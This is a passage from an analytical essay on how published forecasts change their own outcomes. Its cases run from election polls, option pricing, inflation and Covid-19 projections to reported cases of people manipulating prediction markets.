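In a second experiment, in 2014, the researchers sent about 80,000 households a postcard showing either a close poll or a lopsided one. Again they found no significant difference in turnout, and they could rule out an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points from the close poll. Some people probably threw the card away unread. If only half the recipients read it, the limit for those who did would be about 1.6 points, still less than half the effect of a 70% forecast in the game. Combining both experiments, the researchers concluded that voters' beliefs about closeness explain at most 13% of the tendency for turnout to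 be higher in close races. Most of it must come from something else, such as harder campaigning.

These experiments used polls, and vote shares had no detectable effect in the voting game, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Researchers could test the effect of win probabilities directly by showing them to randomly chosen voters and then checking official records to see whether those people voted. Westwood and colleagues agree that field experiments are needed.

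Effects have been larger when people learned the result almost for certain before voting. Until a reform changed the timetable, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls had revealed the national result. Westwood and colleagues report that turnout was 12 percentage points lower when the exit polls came first. But the reform took effect in all the territories at the same time, so other changes between those elections could have contributed to the difference. In the United States, television networks have sometimes announced a winner while people on the West Coast were still voting, and most studies have found only small reductions in turnout there.

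### Bandwagons and underdogs

A forecast may also change how people vote. In his theoretical work on elections, Simon allowed for voters moving toward the leading candidate or away from it, and later researchers have found both.

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, measured something close to the slope of a response function. They asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum, then told them what percentage of the public supported each one. The percentages were random numbers from 20 to 80. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% increased respondents' own support by an average of 8.1 percentage points, a slope of 8.1/60, or about 0.14. Allowing for sampling error, the slope could be from about 0.06 to 0.21.

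They conclude that polls can be self-fulfilling prophecies and produce cascades of opinion, but a slope of 0.14 is too small for a cascade. As with repeated retraining, an error grows from one round to the next only if the slope is above 1. If a faulty poll reported 60% support for a policy that 50% of people supported, support would rise to 51.4%, and an accurate poll would then lower it to 50.2%.

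The effect also varied widely by issue. It was 13.5 points for free trade agreements, 6.3 for troop withdrawals from Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing of elections, and the last two were not statistically significant. Respondents were not divided along party lines on free trade, and fewer of them had a firm view of it. People with strong opinions on any of the issues were affected least. In another experiment, described in LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018), people who saw polls on policy issues held much the same opinions as people who did not, although there were signs of a bandwagon effect on vaccination among those who changed their idea of what others thought.

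Polls can influence many voters and still have an average effect near zero if about as many switch to leading parties as to trailing ones. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) followed 1,007 Polish voters through the 2019 parliamentary election. Voters who switched to a leading party tended to do worse on a quiz about Polish politics, while those who switched to a trailing party tended to care more about equality. The researchers then varied political knowledge and concern for fairness in simulated elections and found a similar pattern.

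The balance also seems to vary between countries. Lammers and colleagues describe a natural experiment in Brazil's 2018 presidential election, when technical faults made some people vote after the first results came out. Those voters favoured the leading candidate. In India, where a ban on publishing polls took effect at different times in different states, trailing parties did better where polls were available.

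### What a narrow lead is worth

The largest study of how voters respond to other voters' choices comes from France, where many elections have two rounds a week apart and up to four candidates can qualify for the second. *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects* (Granzier, Pons and Tricaud, 2019) examined 22,557 races between 1958 and 2017, comparing pairs of candidates with nearly identical vote counts in the first round. Which of the two finished ahead was close to chance, so any systematic difference between them a week later must be due to their ranking.

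| First-round position | Increase in chance of staying in the race | Increase in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1st instead of 2nd | 5.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 2nd instead of 3rd | 23.5 points | 9.9 points |
| 3rd instead of 4th | 14.6 points | 2.2 points |

Part of the effect comes from candidates dropping out, often because allied parties agree that the lower-placed candidate should withdraw. Voters also respond to the ranking. Among candidates who stayed in, finishing first instead of second added at least 1.3 percentage points to their share of the second-round vote. The researchers found no sign that campaign spending caused this, and no evidence in 76,679 newspaper articles that the higher-placed candidate received more coverage.

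Some of these voters were probably trying to keep out a third candidate whom they disliked. But the advantage of finishing first remained when only two candidates had qualified and there was no third to keep out. Granzier and colleagues conclude that some people simply like to vote for the winner. They found similar advantages in 4,075 races in 19 other countries.

An official first-round result is a stronger signal than a forecast, because everyone hears the same result and nobody doubts it. If voters did respond to a forecast in the same way, the response function would jump upward at 50%. In an otherwise tied two-candidate race, a candidate would get about 49.35% of the vote if the forecast put her slightly behind and about 50.65% if it put her slightly ahead. As in the bank run example, either figure would prove correct if published, so the forecaster's choice between them would decide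 the result.

### Why crowded races react more

In a general election between two parties, most voters have a strong preference before they see any forecast, and they learn most of what they want to know from the party label. They also gain nothing by abandoning the candidate they prefer, since there is no third candidate to keep out. Primaries, in which the members or supporters of one party choose its candidate, lack these restraints. The candidates often agree on most issues, so voters give up little by switching between them, and a vote for someone with no chance may be wasted.

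Suppose 40% of voters support a conservative, 31% support a liberal named Ann, and 29% support another liberal, Beth. If nobody switches, the conservative wins. If a poll reports these figures and half of Beth's supporters move to Ann, Ann wins with 45.5%. But if the poll wrongly puts Beth ahead of Ann by 31% to 29%, half of Ann's supporters may move to Beth, who then wins with 44.5%. The two-point error changes the winner, even though the voters who switched had good reason to do so.

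The French results fit this account. The effects of ranking were much larger when the two candidates came from the same side of politics. The advantage of finishing first was also greater when the third candidate was close behind, which is when splitting the vote is riskiest. In the policy experiment, too, people responded most to the poll on free trade, where party loyalty gave them the least guidance.

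Early money and endorsements may strengthen the effect. A primary candidate who looks likely to lose may run out of money before most people have voted, whereas a major party's nominee will be on the ballot regardless of the forecasts.

### Market prices as signals to party elites

A forecast can affect an election by influencing a few powerful people, even if it changes no voter's mind. Shortly before the 2016 election, FBI Director James Comey told Congress that he was reopening an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He has since said he was certain at the time that she would win. Westwood and colleagues also cite reports that the Obama administration's confidence that she would win contributed to its muted response to Russian interference. Forecasts may have encouraged this confidence, but Comey and the administration had many other reasons to expect her to win.

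In 2024, prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, drew much of the attention. Traders and journalists commonly read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, a preprint by a researcher at a company in Dubai, argues that such prices help donors, journalists and party officials to coordinate. A donor may privately think that a candidate is finished but hesitate to be the first to withdraw support. He can infer from a widely quoted price that others think so too, and they can infer that he probably knows it. Depositors in a bank run reason in a similar way.

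Nechepurenko's main example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. On the market Polymarket, the chance that Biden would withdraw reportedly rose from about 19% before his debate with Donald Trump on 27 June to about 50% the next day. Biden withdrew on 21 July. But the donors and officials had all seen the debate, as well as the polls and press coverage that followed it, so the effect of the price is again hard to separate from the effect of the debate. Nechepurenko accepts that the available evidence can't show whether the price hastened Biden's decision.

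He also proposes an index of how likely a price movement is to influence people:

credibility = persistence × agreement × breadth

Persistence is high if the price keeps moving in the same direction over half an hour and low if it reverses. Agreement is high if nearly all the trading is on one side. Breadth is high if many traders hold the contracts and low if a few hold most of them. After the debate, Trump's price on Polymarket jumped by 11 cents but was only 2 cents above its starting point four hours later, and the index was about 0.15. After the July attempt to assassinate Trump, the price also rose by 11 cents but stayed there, and the index was about 0.68.

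These values are rough. Nechepurenko had no figures for breadth and assumed it was the same in each case, and he judged agreement from other researchers' descriptions of the trading. The index also gives a high score to one-sided buying, which he acknowledges can be a sign of manipulation in a thinly traded market. Above all, he did not compare the index with what donors or journalists later did. He takes it as established that elites respond to such signals much more than voters do, but in one of the two studies he cites for this, Rothschild and Malhotra asked members of the public for their views on policy.

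A price can coordinate people only if they are all looking at the same one. During the 2024 campaign, the main markets often gave different chances for the same event. Nechepurenko reports that on 62 of the last 65 days, the prices of the contracts on Trump and Kamala Harris failed to add up to $1 on at least one major platform. Polymarket, the most visible platform, was the least accurate by one measure, with 67% of its markets predicting the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% at Kalshi and 93% at the much smaller PredictIt. The platforms differ in too many ways to explain the gap, but the price that journalists quote evidently doesn't have to come from the platform with the best record.

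## What economic and epidemic forecasts do to their targets

Options traders in Chicago in the 1970s acted on published numbers far more directly than voters or donors do. They used printed sheets of theoretical prices to decide which options to buy and sell. Economic forecasts and Covid-19 projections affect outcomes less directly, through wage bargains, interest rates and social distancing, so their effects are harder to measure.

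### Option prices in Chicago

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a certain date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its value. Robert C. Merton, whose father had coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", derived the same formula in another way. Leaving out interest, it is

value = S × Φ(d) − K × Φ(d − σ√T), where d = ln(S/K)/(σ√T) + σ√T/2

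Here S is the share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years, and Φ the bell-curve function used earlier for election forecasts. The volatility, σ, measures how much the share price varies over a year. Nobody can look it up, but a trader can run the formula backwards to find the option's implied volatility, which is the value of σ at which the formula gives the option's market price. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility.

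Suppose a share costs $100 and two call options on it expire in six months. The first has a strike price of $100 and sells for $5.64, which implies a volatility of 20%. The second has a strike price of $110 and sells for $4.75, which implies 30%. At a volatility of 20%, the second would be worth only $2.21. A trader who trusts the formula sells the second option and buys the first to limit the risk. If enough traders do this, the price of the second falls and the price of the first rises until both imply the same volatility.

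The sociologists MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argued that traders' use of the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula helped to make it accurate on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, describes how prices moved closer to those the formula predicted. Black and Scholes had tested their formula on a broker's records from the small New York options market and found only an approximate fit. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices in Chicago fitted even less well. Black then sold sheets of theoretical prices to traders, who used them to spot overpriced or underpriced options. By the second half of the 1970s, the remaining discrepancies were too small to matter economically.

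The formula also helped to change the market's rules. It assumes that traders can borrow freely, sell shares they do not own without penalty, and trade at no cost, none of which was true in 1973. A US rule called Regulation T, for example, barred investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Regulators later let the exchange's professional dealers do so if their shareholdings stayed close to the hedge that the formula recommended, so using the formula made its assumption about borrowing true for them. The exchange's lawyer also recalled that the formula had ended official worries that options were a form of gambling, although this is one participant's memory of why opinion changed.

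The fit broke down after 19 October 1987, when futures on the S&P 500 share index fell by 29% in a day. The formula assumes that percentage changes in share prices follow a bell curve, which would make the chance of such a fall about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Losses nearly bankrupted enough dealers to threaten the exchanges. Since then, options that pay out after a large fall in share prices have had higher implied volatilities than other options on the same shares, a pattern called the volatility skew. MacKenzie reports that the known frequency of large falls does not fully explain the size of the skew, and suggests that dealers may be protecting the market against another crash.

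### Using a model, changing behaviour and making it true

MacKenzie's book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) separates three claims that people often treat as one when they call an economic model performative. The weakest, which he calls generic performativity, is that people outside universities use the model, which can often be observed. Effective performativity is the claim that using the model changes what happens. Observing its use is not enough to establish this, because people may cite a model to justify something they would have done anyway. Two critics suggested that this happened with game theory in the US auctions of radio spectrum.

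The strongest claim is that using a model makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie calls this Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who emphasised that things such as money exist because people treat them as real. MacKenzie calls the opposite effect, in which using a model makes it less accurate, counterperformativity. The two correspond to self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts.

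MacKenzie avoids the older term "self-fulfilling prophecy" partly because it suggests that the effect works only through belief. A model built into trading software or an exchange's rules can affect people who doubt it or have never heard of it. The term also suggests that the original idea was false or arbitrary, and he denies that traders could have made any formula come true. If an algebra mistake had doubled the formula's values, traders who bought at those prices would have steadily lost money to those who sold to them. The formula's influence was therefore more limited than that of the festival organisers, who could announce any number of visitors and see it come true. Prices moved toward the formula's values, but only values close to what options were worth to traders could have lasted.

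*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) applies MacKenzie's distinctions outside finance and claims that machine-learning systems in use are at least effectively performative. In its example, a prosecutor's office uses scores to decide which cases get attention, and this changes which witnesses its staff interview. The example does not establish the stronger claim that the cases come to match their scores.

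In *MacKenzie's Engine*, the sociologist Healy (2006) warned that the standard for calling economics performative might be too low. Markets consist of what people do, so in a trivial sense people "perform" every market. The Chicago case is interesting only if using this particular formula brought prices closer to its predictions than they would otherwise have been.

### Would option prices have converged anyway?

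MacKenzie accepts that a better fit after people adopted a model does not prove that the model caused it. Traders may instead have gradually learned that the formula was correct all along. He answers that a correct formula would not have lost its fit in 1987. But traders may have learned first that the formula was a good guide in ordinary times, and then that share prices can fall much further in a day than it allows. The crash therefore doesn't settle whether the formula caused the earlier improvement in fit.

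Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, instead takes the crash as proof that financial markets never fitted the theory behind the formula, and concludes that the model never became self-fulfilling. The disagreement is partly about whether only the formula's option prices had to come true, or its assumptions as well. Traders with price sheets could push option prices toward the formula's values, but their trades could not make changes in share prices follow a bell curve. The formula could therefore fit option prices for a decade while one of its main assumptions remained false.

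Another possible explanation is that prices became more consistent simply because more people were trading in one place. *Option Markets and Implied Volatility* (Mixon, 2009) supports this possibility. It found that some aspects of how traders priced options did not change when trading grew rapidly after 1973, and concluded that the new exchanges directly caused that growth, while the formula refined what traders were already doing. The fit was poor in Chicago's early months, so an organised exchange did not produce good agreement at once, but a young exchange with few traders might have had erratic prices in any case.

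Even the fit between an option-pricing model and market prices is hard to measure. When the economist Mark Rubinstein tested such models on the exchange's records, he found the same option on Polaroid shares trading at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price stayed at $37.50. He averaged such prices and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, when traders often had unusual reasons for their trades. These choices were sensible, but they mean the "market price" in such a test depends partly on the researcher's decisions.

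A stronger test would look for mistakes in Black's sheets. If he had overestimated the volatility of some shares, and only the options on those shares had then risen in price, the sheets would be the likely cause. A mistake would separate the effect of the published number from the effect of the facts behind it, as the faulty election-night forecast did in 2018.

### How an inflation forecast enters wages and prices

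Machine learning systems usually make a separate prediction for each person. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that in macroeconomics the influence comes from a single forecast of the whole economy. The effect of that forecast is hard to isolate because no comparable group of people lives in the same economy without the forecast.

Suppose a central bank forecasts inflation of 4% when people had expected 2%. A trade union that believes the forecast asks for a larger pay rise so that its members' wages keep up. A firm that changes its prices once a year raises them by more, because it expects its costs and its competitors' prices to go up. A household considering a 5% loan to buy a car realizes that higher inflation will reduce the real cost of repaying it, so it borrows and buys sooner. All three reactions push inflation up, toward the forecast.

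The bank can push the other way by raising interest rates, which makes borrowing more expensive and reduces spending. Suppose inflation would be 2% if the bank forecast 2%. For each point that the forecast exceeds 2%, wage and price setters add half a point to inflation, while the bank's response takes off 0.8 points:

inflation = 2 + (0.5 − 0.8) × (forecast − 2)

A forecast of 4% then leads to inflation of 1.4%, but it would lead to 3% if the bank did nothing. The forecast is self-fulfilling through wages and prices but self-defeating through interest rates, and the net effect depends on which is larger. These numbers are invented, and in practice interest rates take many months to affect prices.

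Comparing past forecasts with later inflation has the same problem as in elections, because a rise in the price of oil, for example, would raise both. Random assignment avoids this problem when measuring how information changes people's expectations. In *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022), Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans and gave them different kinds of information about inflation. Reading the full statement from a meeting of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed people's expectations about as much as learning its inflation target. Reading a news report about the meeting had about half the effect. Official communication can therefore change what people expect. But most people hear of it through the news, if at all, so the effect outside the experiment is probably much smaller.

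A second experiment, reported in *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020), tested how expectations affect what firms do. It used a survey of Italian firms in which a randomly chosen group repeatedly received information about recent inflation. Firms that came to expect higher inflation raised their prices and sought more credit, as the self-fulfilling account predicts. But they also cut jobs and investment, though the job cuts disappeared when interest rates were already near their lowest possible level. The information did not include a forecast, so the study measures the effects of changed expectations, not whether a forecast would change them.

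Overly optimistic growth forecasts can eventually reduce growth. Beaudry and Willems (2022), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, studied forecasts by the International Monetary Fund. The officials who lead its work on each country differ in how optimistic they tend to be, and are assigned to countries partly by chance. Countries that received overly optimistic forecasts for this reason tended to have economic contractions a few years later, apparently because governments, firms and households had taken on too much debt. This is unusually good evidence of an effect on output, but optimistic officials also advise governments in private, so the published forecasts may not have caused the whole effect.

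### When a central bank proves its forecast wrong

A central bank may forecast 4% inflation on the assumption that interest rates stay where they are, raise rates because of that forecast, and then see inflation of 2%. Comparing the two figures cannot show whether the forecast was correct, because the forecast assumed no rate rise. Without the rise, inflation might have reached 4%, or it might have been 2% anyway.

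A 2023 post on Econlib, an economics website, goes further and concludes that economists should be worse at forecasting now than they were 120 years ago, because the Federal Reserve now reads forecasts of recession or high inflation and tries to prevent both. Before the United States had a central bank, news of a gold discovery in California could have supported a forecast of faster growth in 1849, because no authority would have tried to offset it. This argument differs from the familiar claim that nobody can predict share prices because they already reflect all public information. Wages adjust slowly, so forecasters ought to be able to predict some changes in output if there were no central bank.

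Whether forecasting has become worse depends on the measure. Suppose that without a central bank, inflation would vary around 2% as the sum of two independent parts, a foreseeable one with a standard deviation of 2 points and an unforeseeable one with a standard deviation of 1 point. A good forecaster could then explain 4/5 of the variance, or 80%. If the bank offsets three-quarters of every foreseeable change, the standard deviation of the foreseeable part falls to 0.5 points, and the same forecaster can explain only 0.25/1.25 of the variance, or 20%. The forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point in both cases.

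The forecaster now looks much less skilful, but the typical error is still 1 point if the forecast allows for the bank's response. A forecaster who ignores that response has a typical error of √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8 points. The Econlib argument is therefore plausible for the share of changes that forecasters can predict, but not necessarily for the size of their errors. The post contains no measurements. Better data and economic theory since the nineteenth century could have improved forecasts even as central banks made the foreseeable changes smaller.

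### Covid-19 projections and the behaviour they assumed

In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour. They called this case unlikely. They also estimated that moderate measures might halve deaths, and they recommended stricter ones.

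Newspapers repeated the figure of 510,000 deaths much more often than the assumption behind it, that there would be no response to the epidemic. When far fewer people died in the first wave, critics cited the figure as a failed forecast. But Britain had gone into lockdown, so the number of deaths could not test that projection. A fair test would compare the outcome with the projection whose assumptions came closest to the measures that governments and individuals took.

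On the day that Ferguson and colleagues published their projections, the British government told people to avoid non-essential contact, and a week later it ordered a lockdown. The timing suggests that the projections caused the response, but ministers could also see overwhelmed hospitals in Italy and rising infections at home. As with donors after a bad debate, the effect of the forecast is hard to separate from the effect of the news behind it, because the two arrived together.

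People also stayed at home without being ordered to. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) used mobile phone records to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring areas with different restrictions. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. Visits fell further where more local deaths had been reported. Private behaviour could therefore strongly affect the course of the epidemic, but people may have been reacting to deaths that had already happened and not to projections.

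Alarming information can make people less willing to take precautions. *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw a high expert estimate of how infectious the virus was, and others saw a low one. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to distance themselves, perhaps because they thought they would catch it anyway. The experiment measured stated willingness rather than actual contacts, so it does not overturn the evidence that people stayed at home. But it means that a frightening projection could prompt a lockdown while making some individuals less careful.

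### Judging a disaster that did not happen

If a warning leads to measures that prevent a disaster, the record may look the same as after a false alarm. A low death toll is then a poor test of the warning, just as the bank's collapse in Kopec's example was a poor test of the economist's theory.

A projection of 510,000 deaths depends on how quickly infections double and what share of infected people die. Researchers can still check those assumptions against data from before people changed their behaviour, or from places that responded later. If infections had been doubling much more slowly than the model assumed, that assumption would be wrong even if a lockdown later reduced deaths.

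Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes a related problem for experts who want people to act. If they predict the disaster they expect if nobody acts, people may act and make them look wrong. If they assume people will act and publish a reassuring figure, people may see less reason to do so. The post suggests that this explains why climate scientists sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers. That is a conjecture, and journalists' preference for dramatic figures could produce the same difference. The post recommends separate forecasts for different responses.

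Groups that collected Covid-19 forecasts from many teams often took another approach and forecast only a few weeks ahead. In a study of Germany and Poland cited by Boeken and colleagues, Johannes Bracher and colleagues chose short horizons so that unknown future changes in public health measures would have little effect on the outcome. Thirteen teams submitted forecasts for one to four weeks ahead between October and December 2020, and the evaluation concentrated on those for one and two weeks ahead.

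Short horizons help because infections take time to appear in official figures. Suppose 1,000 people are infected today, the daily number doubles every week, and each infection enters the official count ten days later. Daily infections keep doubling if people ignore today's forecast, but halve every week from next week onward if they respond to it.

| Weeks after the forecast | Daily reported cases without a response | Daily reported cases with a response |
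|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 740 |
| 2 | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| 4 | 5,900 | 670 |
| 8 | 95,000 | 40 |

The response function is flat for the first two weeks because nothing people do after reading the forecast can affect the cases reported by then. At eight weeks, the two outcomes differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Forecasts of deaths stay unaffected for longer, since people usually die some weeks after infection. Short-horizon forecasts are easier to judge but less useful for deciding on measures whose effects appear later. A hospital can use a two-week forecast to arrange staff, but a government considering a lockdown needs to know what would happen over several months.

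### Comparing the three effects

Option prices are the clearest case of convergence toward a published number. Epidemic forecasts have the greatest scope to make themselves wrong by changing behavior. The economic evidence comes closest to identifying cause and effect, but mostly for individual steps between a forecast's publication and the outcome.

| | Direction | Size | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
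| Option formula | Toward the formula until 1987 | Discrepancies became economically insignificant, but the formula's share of the change is unknown | High that traders used it, moderate that it changed prices |
| Inflation and growth forecasts | Toward the forecast through wages and prices, away from it through interest rates and, later, debt | Measurable changes in expectations and firms' decisions, but no reliable figure for the overall effect on inflation | High for some links, low for the overall effect |
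| Covid-19 projections | Mostly away from projections that assumed no response | Close to zero for one or two weeks, potentially very large over months | High that behaviour changed the epidemic, low for how much of that change the projections caused |

The sizes of these effects are not directly comparable, because none of these studies estimated how much the outcome changes per unit change in the published forecast. Options traders could compare the formula's value with the market price and profit from trades that brought the two together. Most people who read an inflation forecast or an epidemic projection had no such reason to care whether it came true.

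## When people act to make a public forecast true or false

Someone who has bet on an event has a reason to care whether a forecast of it comes true, and may be able to affect the result. When a member of the audience acts this way, they can make an honest forecaster's prediction wrong, even if the forecaster was right about everything except what that person would do.

### When steering pays

Let V be how much better off a person is if an event happens than if it doesn't. Suppose that some action would change the event's chance from p to q, and that it costs c, including any punishment the person expects. The action pays if

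(q − p) × V > c

The person gains by making the event more likely if V is positive and less likely if V is negative. In the second case, q − p is also negative, so the product is positive.

Suppose a prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. When the event has a 5% chance of happening, a trader buys 100,000 contracts at 5 cents each. She pays $5,000, which is also what they are worth on average. If she can raise the chance to 95%, their average value rises to $95,000, so she profits on average from any method that costs less than $90,000. Swinging a national election would cost far more than that, but getting someone to say a particular word in a meeting might cost nothing.

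She would have much less reason to help the market's forecast come true. The same $5,000 would buy about 5,263 contracts against the event at 95 cents each, and preventing the event would raise their value by only $263. When a market is confident, a trader who can defeat its forecast therefore stands to earn far more than one who can fulfil it. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* uses the term "markets for entropy" for this incentive to bet on something unlikely and then bring it about.

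Outside betting markets, people can have a reason to make a forecast true or to make it false. A chief executive who has promised a product by June has a reason to meet that date, because she will look foolish if the product comes out in December. A mayor has a reason to prevent a crime wave that has been forecast for the city.

A trader's potential gain is limited because other people must be willing to sell her 100,000 contracts at 5 cents, and her own buying tends to push the price up. Sellers may also suspect that someone can fix the result. If they see an even chance that somebody will raise the probability from 5% to 95%, the fair price is 50 cents, which mainly reflects the risk of interference.

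The trader may also share control of the outcome with others. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models this as a game in which two players trade and then each take an action, called a vote, that helps decide the result. Some voters may not have traded. A trader who is one of nine committee members can change the decision only if the others are closely divided, so q − p is small and her bet gives her little reason to change her vote.

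### Words, temperatures and speeches

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call about the company's quarterly results by listing Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. Users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words people would say during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Armstrong gave up almost nothing by saying them. When changing an outcome is that easy, even a small bet or the wish to make a joke is enough reason to do it.

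Someone could steer a weather market by tampering with the thermometer used to settle its bets. In April 2026 Polymarket settled bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris using a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April the sensor's reading rose by about 4°C in 12 minutes and then fell back. On 15 April it briefly jumped from 18°C to 22°C. Neighbouring stations recorded nothing similar. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that bets on the two readings won $14,000 and $20,000. The French weather service complained to the police that someone had tampered with its equipment. Weather enthusiasts suggested that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed the cause.

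If someone did heat the sensor, they raised the recorded temperature without warming Paris, much as extra police patrols can raise recorded crime without any change in how people behave. According to *Polymarket* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, without announcing the change, and let the payouts stand. Critics objected that the bets still depended on a single data source. Averaging readings from five stations would make tampering harder, because raising the average by 4°C would mean heating one sensor by 20°C or all five by 4°C.

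Politicians have bet on events that they partly control. In April 2026 the prediction site Kalshi suspended three candidates for the US Congress for five years each because they had bet on their own campaigns. One of them, Minnesota state senator Matthew Klein, had bet $50 that he would win his party's nomination (Cohen 2026, *Kalshi prediction site suspends three political candidates*). Klein apologised and said he had been curious about how the market worked.

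Klein already wanted to win, so a $50 bet is very unlikely to have made him campaign harder. A bet on whether a candidate will enter or leave a race is more dangerous, because the candidate can decide the outcome with an announcement. Mark Moran, another of the three, had bet on an announcement of his own. There is no sign that any of the three changed their plans because of a bet.

### Moving the forecast instead of the event

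George Santos, a former member of Congress, made money from a market on his own behaviour in a different way. Kalshi had offered contracts on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. The law firm account Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) summarises the findings of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets:

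- From 12 February, Santos bought contracts that would pay if he attended.
- On 22 February he asked his followers on X which suit he should wear to the speech. The price rose within hours, and he sold.
- The next day he complained about his journey and suggested that bad weather might cancel the speech, and the price fell. He then posted a video insisting that he would be there, and it rose again.
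- About 40 minutes after the video, he began buying contracts that would pay if he stayed away.
- On the day of the speech he wrote that he was watching it from an airport. Those contracts rose in price, and he sold them too.

Santos made about $17,500. He could decide whether to attend, but he profited by changing what other traders expected and selling before the contracts paid out. The CFTC's findings therefore show that he moved the forecast, but not whether his bets affected his travel plans. He settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*.

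A false forecast can also affect the event itself. In 2017 an unknown polling firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. A member of a chat room for users of the betting site PredictIt claimed to have founded the firm. The price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. Kid Rock shared the poll and later said he would take a "hard look" at running. The firm denied that it had meant to move the market.

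### Rules and penalties

The Santos case was the CFTC's first action over manipulation of a prediction market. Earlier cases concerned insider trading, in which someone misuses information that belongs to others. For example, the CFTC accused a soldier of using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Santos had traded on his own plans, so the CFTC charged him with manipulation instead. If one of his staff had secretly traded on the same plans, that could have been insider trading.

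Of these two offences, insider betting tends to make the price more accurate, because the bet reflects what the insider knows, whereas steering the event makes the earlier price wrong. A market can encourage both. Nechepurenko cites a warning that markets on military and political events pay people to exploit government secrets as well as to leak them.

Kalshi's own rule is much broader than the law. It bans anyone with even slight influence over an event from trading on it. Read literally, it would stop people from betting on any election they can vote in. Kalshi is unlikely to enforce it that way, but the rule lets it act against a trader without proving that they meant to change the outcome.

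How well the penalties deter a trader depends on his chance of being caught. The CFTC made Santos give up his $17,500 profit, pay a further $17,500 and stop trading on the exchanges it regulates for three years. A trader who expected only these financial penalties would lose $17,500 if caught and keep $17,500 if not, so he would expect to profit whenever his chance of being caught was below one half. Kalshi later banned Santos for life and imposed a penalty of $71,356, about four times his profit, according to its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026). A trader who expected to pay both penalties in full would expect to profit only if his chance of being caught were below about one in six.

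Regulators can also discourage contracts whose outcomes are easiest to steer. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* reports that CFTC staff advised exchanges to consider the extra risk of manipulation when a contract depends on one person or a small group. Many such contracts remain on sale. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that Polymarket had investigated dozens of bets on the midterm elections and, according to an unnamed source, had referred at least two to the CFTC. Successful steering may look like good luck, so known cases are a poor guide to how often it happens.

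### Changing the price of Bitcoin

The best measurements of steering come from a market where researchers can see every trade. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines whether holders of these contracts bought or sold Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds of the window to change the result.

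Suppose that a trader holds 20,000 contracts and has a 50% chance of winning. Just before the window closes, she buys $1 million of Bitcoin, which raises that chance to 80% and the expected value of her contracts by $6,000. The price then falls back, and she sells the Bitcoin at a loss of 0.1%, or $1,000. Her expected profit from steering the price is therefore about $5,000.

After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The increase was nearly four times as large when the bet was almost even, which is when trading to move the price is most likely to decide the outcome. In those close windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news should have lasted.

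The researchers then selected the 10% of windows (about 1,600) with the most unusual bursts of late trading and examined those in which the burst went against the leading side.

| Position just before the close | Underdog won in normal windows | Underdog won after a late push |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 41% | 65% |
| One side at 90% to 100% | 1% | 34% |

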